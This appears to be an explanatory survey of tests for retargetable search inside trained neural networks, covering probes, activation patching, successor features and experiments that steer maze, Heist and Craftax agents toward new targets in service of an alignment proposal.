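# Tests for Retargetable Search Inside Trained Neural Networks

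## What a retargetable search is and how one would look for it

A retargetable search is a process that accepts any goal from a broad class and returns a plan for reaching it. This definition follows *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. He called the process "general-purpose search" and considered retargetability its key property, meaning that the same machinery produces a different plan when given a different goal. For example, a route finder accepts any two towns on its map and returns a way to drive from one to the other.

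Programmers wrote the route finder, so they know whether it searches. This is harder to know for a neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, which tunes the weights until the outputs score well, but they don't choose the algorithm that the trained network carries out. A network that gives good routes may find them by searching or in some quite different way.

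### The proposal that gave rise to the question

Wentworth asked because he had proposed, in an earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), to make an AI system safe by finding the search inside it and changing the search's goal. He assumed that the network ends up with an internal concept matching some target its makers would endorse, such as what the user intends, and that training has produced a retargetable search. If both assumptions hold, interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, would find the concept and the search, then set the search's goal input to the concept.

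Retargeting the search is attractive because it would remove the inner alignment problem, the possibility that a trained system works towards a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. Choosing a good goal would remain as hard as before, and Wentworth did not think the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), his annual account of his research programme, still has retargeting the search as its last step.

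The proposal requires a way to detect search. A network that contains no search has no goal input to overwrite. If a researcher edits such a network and its behaviour changes, the edit may have altered only a few learned habits, and the researcher has no reason to expect the change to hold on unfamiliar problems. Detection could also be useful where retargeting is impossible. One commenter on the same post pointed out that developers who could see a search forming around the wrong goal could restart training early, before deploying anything.

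Researchers disagree about whether trained networks contain such a process. Wentworth argued that training favours compact solutions, and that a short search procedure can replace a large store of separate answers. A search procedure can also call itself to solve subproblems. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, splits into a route to Sacramento and a route onward, and one retargetable procedure can find both. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments that search takes much more computation than heuristics, meaning rules that pick or rank options without working out their consequences, and that training strongly favours efficiency. He argued that if a model compares ten plans and takes the best, most of the work went into producing those ten, and a new rule for choosing among them might change little. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post written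 at the AI company Conjecture, adds a difficulty specific to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence. Its layers also don't share weights, so training would have to learn a subroutine again for each place the network uses it. These arguments concern what training is likely to produce, and they don't settle what any particular network does.

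### The parts of a search

Suppose a program has to find the shortest route between two towns. It needs a goal representation, which here is the stored name or position of the destination. It needs a source of candidates, which proposes towns to try next, and a transition model, which gives the town at the end of each road. It also needs an evaluation, which scores the candidates, say by the distance driven so far plus an estimate of the distance left, and a selection, which keeps the best one. In a neural network, these parts would be patterns in the weights and activations (the numbers computed while the network processes an input), and they might not be neatly separated. The goal is the most likely to be separate because, as *Searching for Search* argues, a general-purpose algorithm cannot have its target built in, so the target has to arrive as an input.

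Wentworth's definition specifies a search's inputs and outputs and does not mention these parts. He treated the evaluation of consequences as a way for an outside observer to check that a search has worked, not as a description of how it works inside. Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that a definition this wide seems to include inverting a matrix to solve a least-squares problem, which produces the best answer without weighing proposals against each other. Sourbut would keep the word "search" for algorithms that do weigh proposals. His objection matters for neural networks because a network can learn to map a situation and a goal directly to a good action without comparing any plans. Such a network might well qualify as a search if judged by inputs and outputs alone, but it does not qualify if a search must contain candidates and some evaluation of them.

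The candidates need not be whole plans. On a map where every town has three onward roads there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to drive ten roads in a row, and a program that wrote out each one would waste nearly all of its effort. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, works town by town instead. For each town *n* it has reached, it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the distance driven to get there and h(n) is an estimate of the distance remaining, often the straight line to the destination. It then extends the route with the lowest total. Let the start have roads to three towns, Ash (40 km), Birch (30 km) and Cole (20 km), lying 45, 70 and 100 km from the destination in a straight line. The totals are 85, 100 and 120, so A* extends the route through Ash. If a 50 km road runs from Ash to the destination, the full route is 90 km long. No road is shorter than a straight line, so any route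 through Birch must cover at least 100 km and any route through Cole at least 120. A* can stop there, without having looked at a single road out of either town.

The straight-line estimate is an example of problem relaxation, in which the solver ignores some of the constraints (here, that cars must keep to roads), solves the easier problem, and uses that solution as a guide to the full one. Shah objected that retargeting an A* search requires changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and that it is unclear how to do that for a complicated goal. Wentworth answered that relaxation generates heuristics automatically, and that many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, works for any destination on the map. Another commenter thought this too optimistic and gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose specialised knowledge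 of which positions win would be useless if its goal became to have as many pawns as possible. Shah came to accept that a network could in principle be built the way Wentworth described, though he still expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to the domains they were trained on.

Search can take different forms, which makes it harder to detect. *Searching for Search* notes that a network might compare constraints, or solutions to smaller subproblems, without ever representing a complete candidate plan. An experimenter who looked only for lists of complete plans would then miss the search.

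### Tools for looking inside a network

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes in the activations from the stage before, combines them using its weights, and passes on new ones. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations differ from one input to the next. In a transformer every layer adds its results to a running set of numbers, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the contents of the stream after layer ℓ as

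h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention output) + (MLP output),

where attention moves information between positions in the input, and the MLP (a small network within the layer) transforms the information at each position separately. Researchers can read or alter the stream between any two layers. When they find a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation, they call it a circuit.

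Researchers most often read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from them. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, W and b are learned in training, and g turns the result into a prediction. A researcher could investigate whether a route-finding network has chosen its third town before it outputs the first by recording activations on many route problems, labeling each with the third town in the network's final route, and training a probe on the pairs. High accuracy on new problems would show that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

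A probe may predict the third town accurately even if the network never computed it, because the start and the destination are in the input and, on a small map, a capable enough probe could work out the town by itself. Researchers therefore train the same probe on something simpler and compare the results. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the options, which include simpler representations of the input and a copy of the network with randomised weights. If a probe predicts the third town with 70 per cent accuracy from the raw input and 72 per cent from layer six, the six layers of processing have added very little. Comparing with the randomised network guards against wrongly attributing the probe's accuracy to training, since random layers scramble their input without erasing it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test in which the weights of BERT, a language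 model, were replaced by random ones. A simple probe on its activations for 300 sentences of film reviews still predicted whether a review was positive with better than trivial accuracy.

A further control measures how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also trained the probe on arbitrary labels, and defined its selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the arbitrary one. In identifying parts of speech, a probe on the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, was about as accurate as a probe on random representations but much more selective. Accuracy alone would have hidden this difference.

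*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an especially clear case from small networks trained on formal tasks. On parity (whether a count is odd or even), the real probes scored at least 0.9997, while probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, about what guessing gives. The weakest real result came from a transformer trained to compose rearrangements of three objects, where the probe scored 0.938 and its control about 0.177, which is still a selectivity of about 0.76.

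To find out whether the network uses what a probe can read, researchers have to interfere with the computation. In activation patching they run the network on two inputs, copy chosen activations from one run into the other, and observe the output. With a route finder, one run might head for Ash and the other for Cole. If copying a few numbers from the Cole run makes the Ash run head for Cole, those numbers carry information about the destination that later layers act on. A common score, which Barez and colleagues describe, is the share of the difference that the patch recovers:

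(M_patched − M_original) / (M_donor − M_original),

where M is some measure of the behaviour, here the probability of taking the road to Cole. If that probability is 0.05 in the original run, 0.95 in the donor run and 0.77 after patching, the patch recovers 0.72 / 0.90, or 80 per cent.

Steering does not need a second run. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations, or sets some of them by hand, to push behaviour in a particular direction. Ablation sets a component's contribution to zero or to its average value to see what depends on it. A large drop in performance suggests that the component matters for the behaviour. No drop is harder to interpret, since another part of the network may hold the same information or compensate for the loss. *Refit the Probe* makes a related point in its subtitle, that ablating a single direction in the activations does not test whether the network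 needs the information. Interventions of every kind are limited as evidence about algorithms, but they can show that behaviour depends on some part of the network, which probes alone cannot.

### What would count as evidence

If a network contains a retargetable search, editing its goal representation to stand for another town should make the network produce a sensible route there, without changing its knowledge of the roads. It should also reach new goals zero-shot, finding routes to towns that were never destinations in training, as long as it has learned the roads around them. Harder problems should take more computation, so a town ten roads away should need more layers or more repeated steps than a town two roads away. The same circuit should serve many tasks, so ablating it should damage planning across all of them while leaving other abilities intact.

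These four signatures all follow from what a search is. Decoded plans are a fifth, more indirect kind of evidence. If a probe can decode the later towns of a route from activations before the network has output them, the network represents something about its future course. If the network also uses this information about future states to choose its present move, it is doing look-ahead. Even then, it may not have compared that route with any other, because it could have learned familiar routes whole during training.

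Networks without search can produce each of the five. A goal-conditioned policy, for instance, which maps a situation and a goal directly to an action, will also change course when someone edits the goal. How much a passed test is worth therefore depends on how often networks without search would pass it too. In terms of odds,

odds of search after a pass = odds before × P(pass | search) / P(pass | no search).

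If 90% of networks with search would pass a goal-editing test, and 60% of networks without search would also pass, then a pass multiplies the odds that a network has search by only 1.5. If only 5% of networks without search would pass, it multiplies the odds by 18. Researchers rarely know these rates, so they must argue for them by naming the rival mechanisms and working out how each would do on the test. Passing several tests adds less evidence than it seems to if a single rival mechanism would pass them all.

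*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that interpretability researchers should test their findings against explicit alternative accounts of the computation. Comparing a trained network with a randomised copy is the simplest such test, and the paper calls it a low bar. The test is even weaker for search, because a random network cannot find routes at all. The most informative comparison would be with a trained network that finds routes equally well by means other than search.

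A test gives a false positive when a network without search passes it, and a false negative when a network with search fails it. False negatives are easy to produce because an experiment usually tests something narrower than the hypothesis behind it. *Searching for Search* points out that a researcher who wants to know whether a network proposes candidate routes may end up testing whether it proposes them in a format that a linear probe can read.

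## Mechanisms that can pass for search

Six mechanisms can produce behaviour that resembles retargetable search: a cached policy, a goal-conditioned policy, successor features, a stack of heuristics, fixed-depth look-ahead, and a search whose heuristics suit only one goal. The last two do work out the consequences of actions, but a network that uses either can seem far more retargetable than it is.

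A small example separates the six. A hall has two doors, L and R, and each opens onto a corridor with a room at the end. Door L leads to room 1, which gives a reward of 10. Door R leads to room 2, which gives 5. An agent that has learned this building chooses L. Now consider two separate changes to the original building. In the first, the reward in room 2 rises to 20. In the second, the rewards stay the same, but a builder reroutes the corridors so that door L leads to room 2 and door R to room 1. The right choice is R in both cases. The agent learns of the change without going through either door. For the first change, it starts in room 2 and collects 20. For the second, it starts in each corridor and walks to the end.

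An agent that searches chooses correctly after both changes. It uses its transition model to find the room behind each door, then compares the rooms' rewards, which are 10 and 20 after the reward change and 5 and 10 after the swap.

### Stored answers

A cached policy maps situations to actions and has no goal as input. Here it maps the hall to door L, so it is wrong after both changes. A related mechanism stores a value for each action, 10 for L and 5 for R, and picks the action with the larger value. It fails too, because nothing has updated the value stored for R. *Predictive representations*, a review by Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), traces this weakness to the fact that each value sums reward over a long future. A local change in the environment therefore alters many values at once, and the agent has to relearn each one, whereas a transition model needs correcting in only one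 place. A cached policy can still pass a decoding test, because the destination of a memorized route may be readable in the activations.

A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal as input. If the network receives the two rewards as numbers and has trained on many pairs, it can learn to open L when the first number is larger and R when the second is. It then handles the rise to 20, as long as numbers that large resemble its training data. But after the swap it opens L and gets 5.

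A network that is shown a plan of the building can still choose the right door without searching. If training covered both layouts, it could learn the right door for each of the four combinations of layout and better room. Ten doors and ten rooms give 3,628,800 layouts, too many for a small network to memorise, but it could still find the best room on the plan and read off the door listed beside it, without comparing plans of action. Success across a large number of cases is therefore evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't show that the network searches.

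### Successor features

Successor features are harder to tell apart from search, because they respond correctly to many goals that the agent never trained on. The idea goes back to Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, who described each state by the states likely to follow it. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this from states to features, meaning any measurable properties of what happens at a step. They assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of its features,

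r = φ · w,

where φ lists the features and w says how much each is worth. The value of taking action a in state s, and then following policy π, becomes

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w, with ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …].

Here φ₁ holds the features of the next step, φ₂ those of the step after it, and so on. The discount γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. The vector ψ is a forecast of how much of each feature the agent will encounter, and it contains no information about what those features are worth.

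In the two-door building, let the features be "enters room 1" and "enters room 2", with γ = 0.9. Each room is two steps from the hall, so the forecast is (0.9, 0) for door L and (0, 0.9) for door R. With w = (10, 5), the values are 9 and 4.5, and the agent chooses L. When the reward in room 2 rises to 20, w becomes (10, 20), the values become 9 and 18, and the agent chooses R. It makes this choice with two short multiplications and one comparison, without following any path, because it learned where the doors lead during training.

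The swap exposes the missing transition model. Carvalho and colleagues write Dayan's version for a whole environment as

M = T + γT² + γ²T³ + … = T(I − γT)⁻¹,

where T holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, I is the identity matrix, and M holds the resulting forecasts. They describe M as a compilation of T that discards the individual transitions. An agent usually learns such forecasts one step at a time, by adjusting the entry for the state it has just left. Walking down the rerouted corridor corrects the forecast for the corridor and leaves the one for the hall untouched. The agent still computes 9 for door L, opens it, and finds room 2.

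Successor features also fail after some changes of reward, because each forecast is specific to one policy. Suppose the corridor behind door R has always had a branch to a room 3, which the agent never took because room 3 gave no reward. If the reward in room 3 rises to 50, the forecast for door R still includes only room 2, so the agent keeps choosing L.

Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing forecasts for several policies, ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, one for each task the agent has learned. For a new w, the agent picks the action with the highest value under any of them:

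choose the a that maximises maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w.

They call this generalised policy improvement, and prove that if the forecasts are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored one. It can do better than all of them because it can draw on different policies in different states. Like search, the procedure has a goal representation (w), a set of candidates (the stored policies), an evaluation and a selection. But its candidates are complete policies that the agent already has, and it has no transition model from which to construct new ones.

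A second theorem limits the loss on a new task to

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest trained w + ε),

where φ_max is the largest size a feature vector can have and ε is the error in the stored values. This makes precise the intuition that an agent should do well on tasks close to ones it has learned, though the limit can be very loose. In the two-door building, raising room 2 from 5 to 20 moves w by 15, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 300. The agent in fact loses nothing, and from the hall there are only 18 discounted points to lose.

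Barreto and colleagues had an agent collect objects on the way to an exit, and changed how much each type of object was worth every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks. Successor features more than doubled the average return of another method that also reused old policies, although the agents kept learning within each task. In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained on four of twelve target positions also improved on the other eight. This does not show that the agent could pursue entirely new goals, because the features were the distances to all twelve positions, and so it was learning forecasts about the eight untrained targets throughout its training.

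The designer of such an agent has to supply suitable features or a way to learn them. Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed forward-backward representations, which learn the features and the policies together. Two networks, F and B, approximate the forecasts as a product:

M_z(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′).

The left side is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after action a in state s, if the agent then follows the policy labelled z, and ρ(s′) is the share of s′ in the training data. Given a new reward r, the agent computes

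z = Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′),

summing over states. Multiplying the forecasts by the rewards and adding up shows that the value of an action is simply F(s, a, z) · z, and the agent takes the action for which this is highest. If the approximation were exact, the resulting policy would be optimal for any reward. In practice, z has a limited length and cannot capture every detail of a reward. Because F takes z as an input, the network has learned a different forecast for each policy it may need, so the branch to room 3 need not cause trouble. The layout of the building is still stored in the weights of F, and an agent of this kind fails after the swap.

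### Revaluation tests in psychology

Psychologists use the same pair of changes to study whether people plan or act from habit. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a procedure in which participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then see shorter sequences that start at the second stimulus, just as the agent in the building starts from a corridor instead of the hall. In reward revaluation, the experimenters swap the two rewards. In transition revaluation, they swap the third stimuli but keep each one paired with its original reward. Participants then say which starting stimulus they prefer, and their preference should flip in both conditions.

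Researchers traditionally took success at either reward revaluation or transition revaluation as a sign of model-based learning, in which a person works out the consequences of each option. But a person can also succeed at reward revaluation by using successor forecasts, which are stored predictions of future states. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that choices can look model-based even when the learning rule is the one usually associated with habits, provided that the rule operates on these forecasts. Transition revaluation is the harder test because the stored forecast for the first stimulus is out of date once the transitions change.

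In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. A person who planned every choice from an accurate model should have adjusted equally well to both. Someone who relied entirely on stored forecasts should not have adjusted to changed transitions at all, but participants adjusted to them somewhat. They may have mixed stored forecasts with planning. They may also have rehearsed the sequences in memory before choosing, which would correct the forecasts without planning at the moment of choice.

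Rehearsal of this kind is less of a concern in a trained network, because its weights stay fixed during the test. The difficulty is conveying the change to the network. An experimenter can put the new layout in the input, but then has to show that the network didn't learn a shortcut for reading layouts. Alternatively, the experimenter can edit the stored transitions and keep the goal fixed. An experiment that changes only the goal cannot distinguish search from successor features.

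### Heuristics and short look-ahead

A network may combine several mechanisms. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, predicts that networks will mostly use a complicated stack of heuristics that borrows elements from search. Its example is a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to examine a tree of moves and instead chooses by habits formed over years of examining such trees. An observer who saw only the moves might mistake these habits for search.

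The argument for this view is that a forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces an output, has limited space. A network that spent each layer on one step of a clean search would probably play worse than one that packed several rough rules into every layer. The post also cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055 without its usual tree search. The post acknowledges that this doesn't settle the question, since the network might have been simulating moves internally or might just have had very good heuristics.

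In the two-door building, a simple heuristic would be to take the door on the same side as the better room. If room 1 is on the left and room 2 on the right, this picks the correct door when room 2's value rises to 20 and the wrong one when the corridors cross. A larger stack of heuristics might also check for crossed corridors, and an experimenter who tries only a few layouts could easily mistake it for search. Randomly generated layouts, including unrealistic ones, would be a better test.

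The post predicts that a network trained on the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit) will not rediscover the standard step-by-step solution, and that a language model will use different circuits for chess and Go, although one search algorithm could play both. One commenter disagreed about knapsack and expected the standard solution to appear if the network had more layers than the largest weight limit. Another pointed to experiments in which a 12-layer transformer, given examples of an unfamiliar function in its input, predicted new values about as well as a small network trained on those examples for 5,000 steps. The commenter took this as a sign that transformers can learn something close to a general procedure. The experiments tested learning from examples, not planning, but they weaken the argument that a forward pass is too limited to run general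 algorithms.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* also describes how look-ahead of limited depth could fit into a transformer. Attention narrows a large set of options, the MLP layers compute something about those that remain, and the residual stream keeps track of the position, so one layer could simulate a move and a later one evaluate it. A network that looks two moves ahead, through the door and down the corridor, passes both tests in the two-door building. Even one move can be enough if the network has a successor forecast for the corridor, because that forecast is up to date. If the builder adds five junctions between the doors and the rooms and makes the change at the last one, both networks must rely on stored estimates and will probably choose wrongly. Varying the distance between the choice and the change can therefore distinguish short look-ahead from deeper search, though the two differ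 only in degree, since a single forward pass limits the depth of any search.

*Searching for Searching for Search* goes further and doubts that the boundary is useful at all. It uses Abram Demski's distinction between selection, which generates and evaluates several options, and control, which acts on one option by rule, as a thermostat does. The distinction is blurry, since one can describe a thermostat as a search over "up" and "down". The post proposes looking instead for substeps such as generating, evaluating, comparing and eliminating options. These are easier to define than search as a whole, though finding an evaluation step would not by itself reveal the goal or how to change it.

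### Search tuned to one goal

A network may have a transition model, candidates and a comparison, and still fail when its goal changes. Suppose the agent in the hall stores an estimate of the most reward each door could lead to, with a ceiling of 11 for L and 6 for R. It examines the door with the higher ceiling first, and stops if no other ceiling exceeds the reward it has found. When the reward in room 2 rises to 20, the agent follows L in its model, finds 10, and stops because R's ceiling is only 6. After the swap, it finds only 5 through L, so it examines R and finds 10. It therefore fails the reward change and passes the swap, the opposite of successor features.

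| Mechanism | Room 2 rises to 20 | Doors swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Cached policy | L, wrong | L, wrong |
| Goal-conditioned policy, one layout in training | R, right | L, wrong |
| Successor features | R, right | L, wrong |
| Heuristic: door on the better room's side | R, right | L, wrong |
| Two-move look-ahead | R, right | R, right |
| Search with ceilings from the old rewards | L, wrong | R, right |
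| Search without goal-specific heuristics | R, right | R, right |

An experimenter who tried only the reward change would credit the successor-feature agent with search and deny it to an agent that does search.

Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth's retargeting proposal, mainly disagreed about how common such ceilings would be in real networks. Shah's objection about A* heuristics depends on the kind of system. He distinguished a system that formulates subgoals and hands them to an A* subroutine from a system that is itself a single A* search for one goal. In the single-goal system, he saw no reason training would keep the heuristics general, since any shortcut that served the one goal would improve efficiency. Wentworth replied that he had roughly the subroutine in mind. A subroutine that has to handle many subproblems needs heuristics that work for many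 targets, and it would either generate them itself or take them from a general-purpose library. Retargeting would then apply only to the outermost call, leaving the search free to set its own subgoals.

The commenter who raised Stockfish thought specialised search would still outperform general search. Giving Stockfish the goal of hoarding pawns would mean recomputing its tables of solved endgames, and finding equally good rules for judging positions would probably take a separate learning process. The commenter also expected heuristics to multiply the speed of a search, as a good sorting algorithm does compared with shuffling at random, so a general method could not keep up. Another participant answered that a system able to handle many unfamiliar tasks must already be mostly general, and might pursue a new goal inefficiently but well enough.

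Wentworth's reply that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal fits some heuristics much better than others. Straight-line distance takes the destination as an input, whereas Stockfish's evaluation takes only a position and estimates who is winning, so the goal is built into it. Problem relaxation could generate a new estimate for a new goal, but only in a network that has learned to perform the relaxation and not just stored its results. Training on a single goal does little to encourage this learning compared with training on many goals, which suggests that experimenters are more likely to find retargetable search in networks trained on varied goals.

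The effect of losing a heuristic also depends on how long the search can run. On the map with Ash, Birch and Cole, A* without its straight-line estimate would extend the routes through Cole and Birch before the one through Ash, but it would still find the 90 km route. A network with a fixed number of layers can't run longer to do this extra work, as an ordinary program can, so it gets some answers wrong.

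### How much competence survives a change of goal

Retargetability therefore comes in degrees, and an experimenter can measure it by the competence that survives a change of goal. Barreto and colleagues scaled the results for their simulated arm in a way that suits this purpose. On their scale, 0 is the performance of an untrained agent and 1 that of an agent trained separately on each target. For a network given a new goal, the same idea yields

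retained competence = (score after the change − random score) / (score of a specialist − random score),

where the specialist is a similar network trained on the new goal from the start. When room 2 rises to 20, a random choice of door averages 15 and a specialist gets 20. The successor-feature agent gets 20 and scores 1. The cached policy gets 10 and scores −1, worse than chance, because it competently pursues the old goal. Stockfish asked to hoard pawns would probably land somewhere between 0 and 1, since its search would still work and much of its judgement would not.

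The score depends heavily on which goals the experimenter tries. In the building with the extra branch, an agent with a single stored forecast for each door scores 1 when room 2 changes and fails when room 3 does. An average over a few convenient goals would hide this dependence. A plot of the score against the distance between each new goal and the nearest training goal is more informative. Barreto and colleagues' bound uses the same distance.

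## Changing a network's goal by editing its activations

To test whether a network has a goal that someone could reset, an experimenter first looks for activations that represent the goal, either by seeing which ones change when the target changes or by training a probe. The experimenter then overwrites those activations but leaves the input picture or map unchanged, so it still shows the old target. If the agent heads for the new target, the experimenter measures how reliably it gets there, ideally comparing this with how reliably the same agent gets there when the input shows the target in the new place.

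The input has to stay the same because any network that reads its target from the input will respond when the input changes. An edit can also show which activations the later layers rely on for the target. The agent's competence after the edit matters because damaging the network also changes its behaviour. For example, an agent that starts walking into walls has not acquired a new goal.

Researchers have tried to retarget three game-playing agents in roughly this way, with quite different results.

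### A maze network with eleven cheese-tracking channels

Mini, Grietzer et al. (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that the agent collects more reward. The network has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, which process an image region by region and preserve its layout. At each step, it receives a picture of the whole maze and moves the mouse up, down, left or right, or keeps it still, without any memory of earlier steps. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, and the mouse sometimes still goes there when the cheese is elsewhere.

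Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Each number corresponds to a region of the maze. The researchers moved the cheese around and found that the positive values in 11 of the channels followed it.

To find out whether the network uses these channels, the researchers applied a form of activation patching called resampling. They ran the network on a second maze and copied the activations of the 11 channels into its run on the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, copying them from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should change nothing. The researchers measured the network's most probable move at the decision square, the fork where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner separate. Over 200 mazes, copying from a maze with the cheese somewhere else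 changed that move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The patch may also have worked in some of the other 60%, since the route to the new position may well begin with the same move. The 11% suggests that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position.

A comparison across all the open squares of 30 mazes gave a weaker result. Copying the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average when the cheese's position was random and by 0.88% when it was the same, so about 70% of the effect did not depend on where the cheese was. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's position made little difference. Mini and colleagues thought the results somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicted, and suggested they might have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour.

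They then edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the mouse walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and computed

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where pᵢ is the probability that the mouse takes the i-th step of the direct route to the target. A mouse that takes every correct step with probability 0.9 scores 0.9, however long the route. In 13 × 13 mazes the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also pass on the position of the cheese by other means.

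The score is lenient. Suppose a target lies ten steps away, and the mouse takes nine of the steps with probability 0.95 each but takes the right turn at the one important fork with probability only 0.05. The score is 0.71, higher than either average, although the mouse would complete the direct route only about 3% of the time. The averages show that the edit attracts the mouse to the target, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the mouse gets there.

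The target's location mattered a great deal. When the researchers edited seven of the channels together, the score was about 0.9 for squares on the route from the start to the top right corner. It fell below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off that route and levelled off at about 0.2, the score of a mouse choosing evenly among its five actions. The edit still raised the score at every distance, by a factor of about five for some squares near the route. It worked less well in larger mazes. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

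Some edits could change the mouse's behaviour without giving it any target. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* describes channel 121, whose activations have a high sum when the path to the cheese leads up. In mazes like those used in training, a sum above 30 means the cheese is almost certainly up, but the signal is less reliable in other mazes. Raising this channel's activations would presumably push the mouse upwards from any square. The edit to channel 55 does more, because the same fixed number makes the mouse turn left at one square and right at another, as the route requires.

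### An agent with four possible targets

The maze network had only one kind of object to look for. In 2026, a master's student at the University of Cape Town ran similar experiments on Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze. The player has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The student trained a network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps, until it played almost perfectly.

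The main test used a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, so the agent could go straight to any of the four. Without intervention, it took the blue key first in 93% of trials. This suggests that the agent did not choose targets by comparing the effort each required, since nothing about the maze made the blue key the best first target.

The student then added the same number to every activation in a layer. In one of the later convolutional layers, an offset of +4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94% of trials, while −5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. Much smaller offsets were enough in an earlier layer, where +0.30 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time. The gem was the hardest target to steer the agent toward, and the best result, 50%, came from an offset to the first layer. In most of these trials the agent still collected something, so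 it could still navigate.

Red needed a negative offset in one layer and a positive one in another, and the student could find the right values only by trying many, so the offsets don't behave like a goal setting with four positions. Nobody could use such an offset to send the agent to a fifth place.

The student observed that activations are strongly negative over the parts of the maze the agent has yet to visit. When the agent collects an object, the values around it rise towards zero. In one channel the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent emptied the maze. The student's explanation is that adding a positive number to all the activations makes them resemble those of a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This does not explain why negative offsets lead to the red key, which also puzzled the student.

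The student used this explanation to make a more precise edit, setting the activations to zero over three arms of the cross. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, and it still avoided the zeroed regions after the student shuffled the objects among the arms. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough, but leaving out just one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%. The edit works by removing places from consideration, so it can send the agent to whatever object is left. The experiment did not show that it could send the agent to an empty square.

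Zero lies within the normal range of these activations, so this is the strongest evidence in the study. The student also tried setting one channel to a chosen value at a single location. Many of these patches redirected the agent, but most of those that did needed values above the 99.9th percentile of what the channel normally produces. A network may respond predictably to values that never occur in ordinary play, but such responses are little evidence of how it picks targets without intervention.

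### An agent without a readable goal

Thomas Bush tested Wentworth's proposal more directly. In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, he used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a transformer with about 5 million weights for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The game rewards the player for completing a long list of achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Bush chose the game because it might encourage an agent to learn one long-range planning ability and use it to pursue many different goals.

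Bush trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes he trained on the raw observation alone. In Craftax, what the player can see and what it carries usually make the next step obvious. Bush also tried to steer the agent toward something else by adding the probes' vectors to its activations, but this had no effect on its goals.

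Bush concluded that the agent does not explicitly represent its goals in its activations. The probe results alone can't establish this, because the network may compute and use a goal that is also easy to predict from the input. The failed steering is further evidence, but a probe can read a goal well from a direction that later layers don't respond to. Bush limited the negative result to the technique he had tried.

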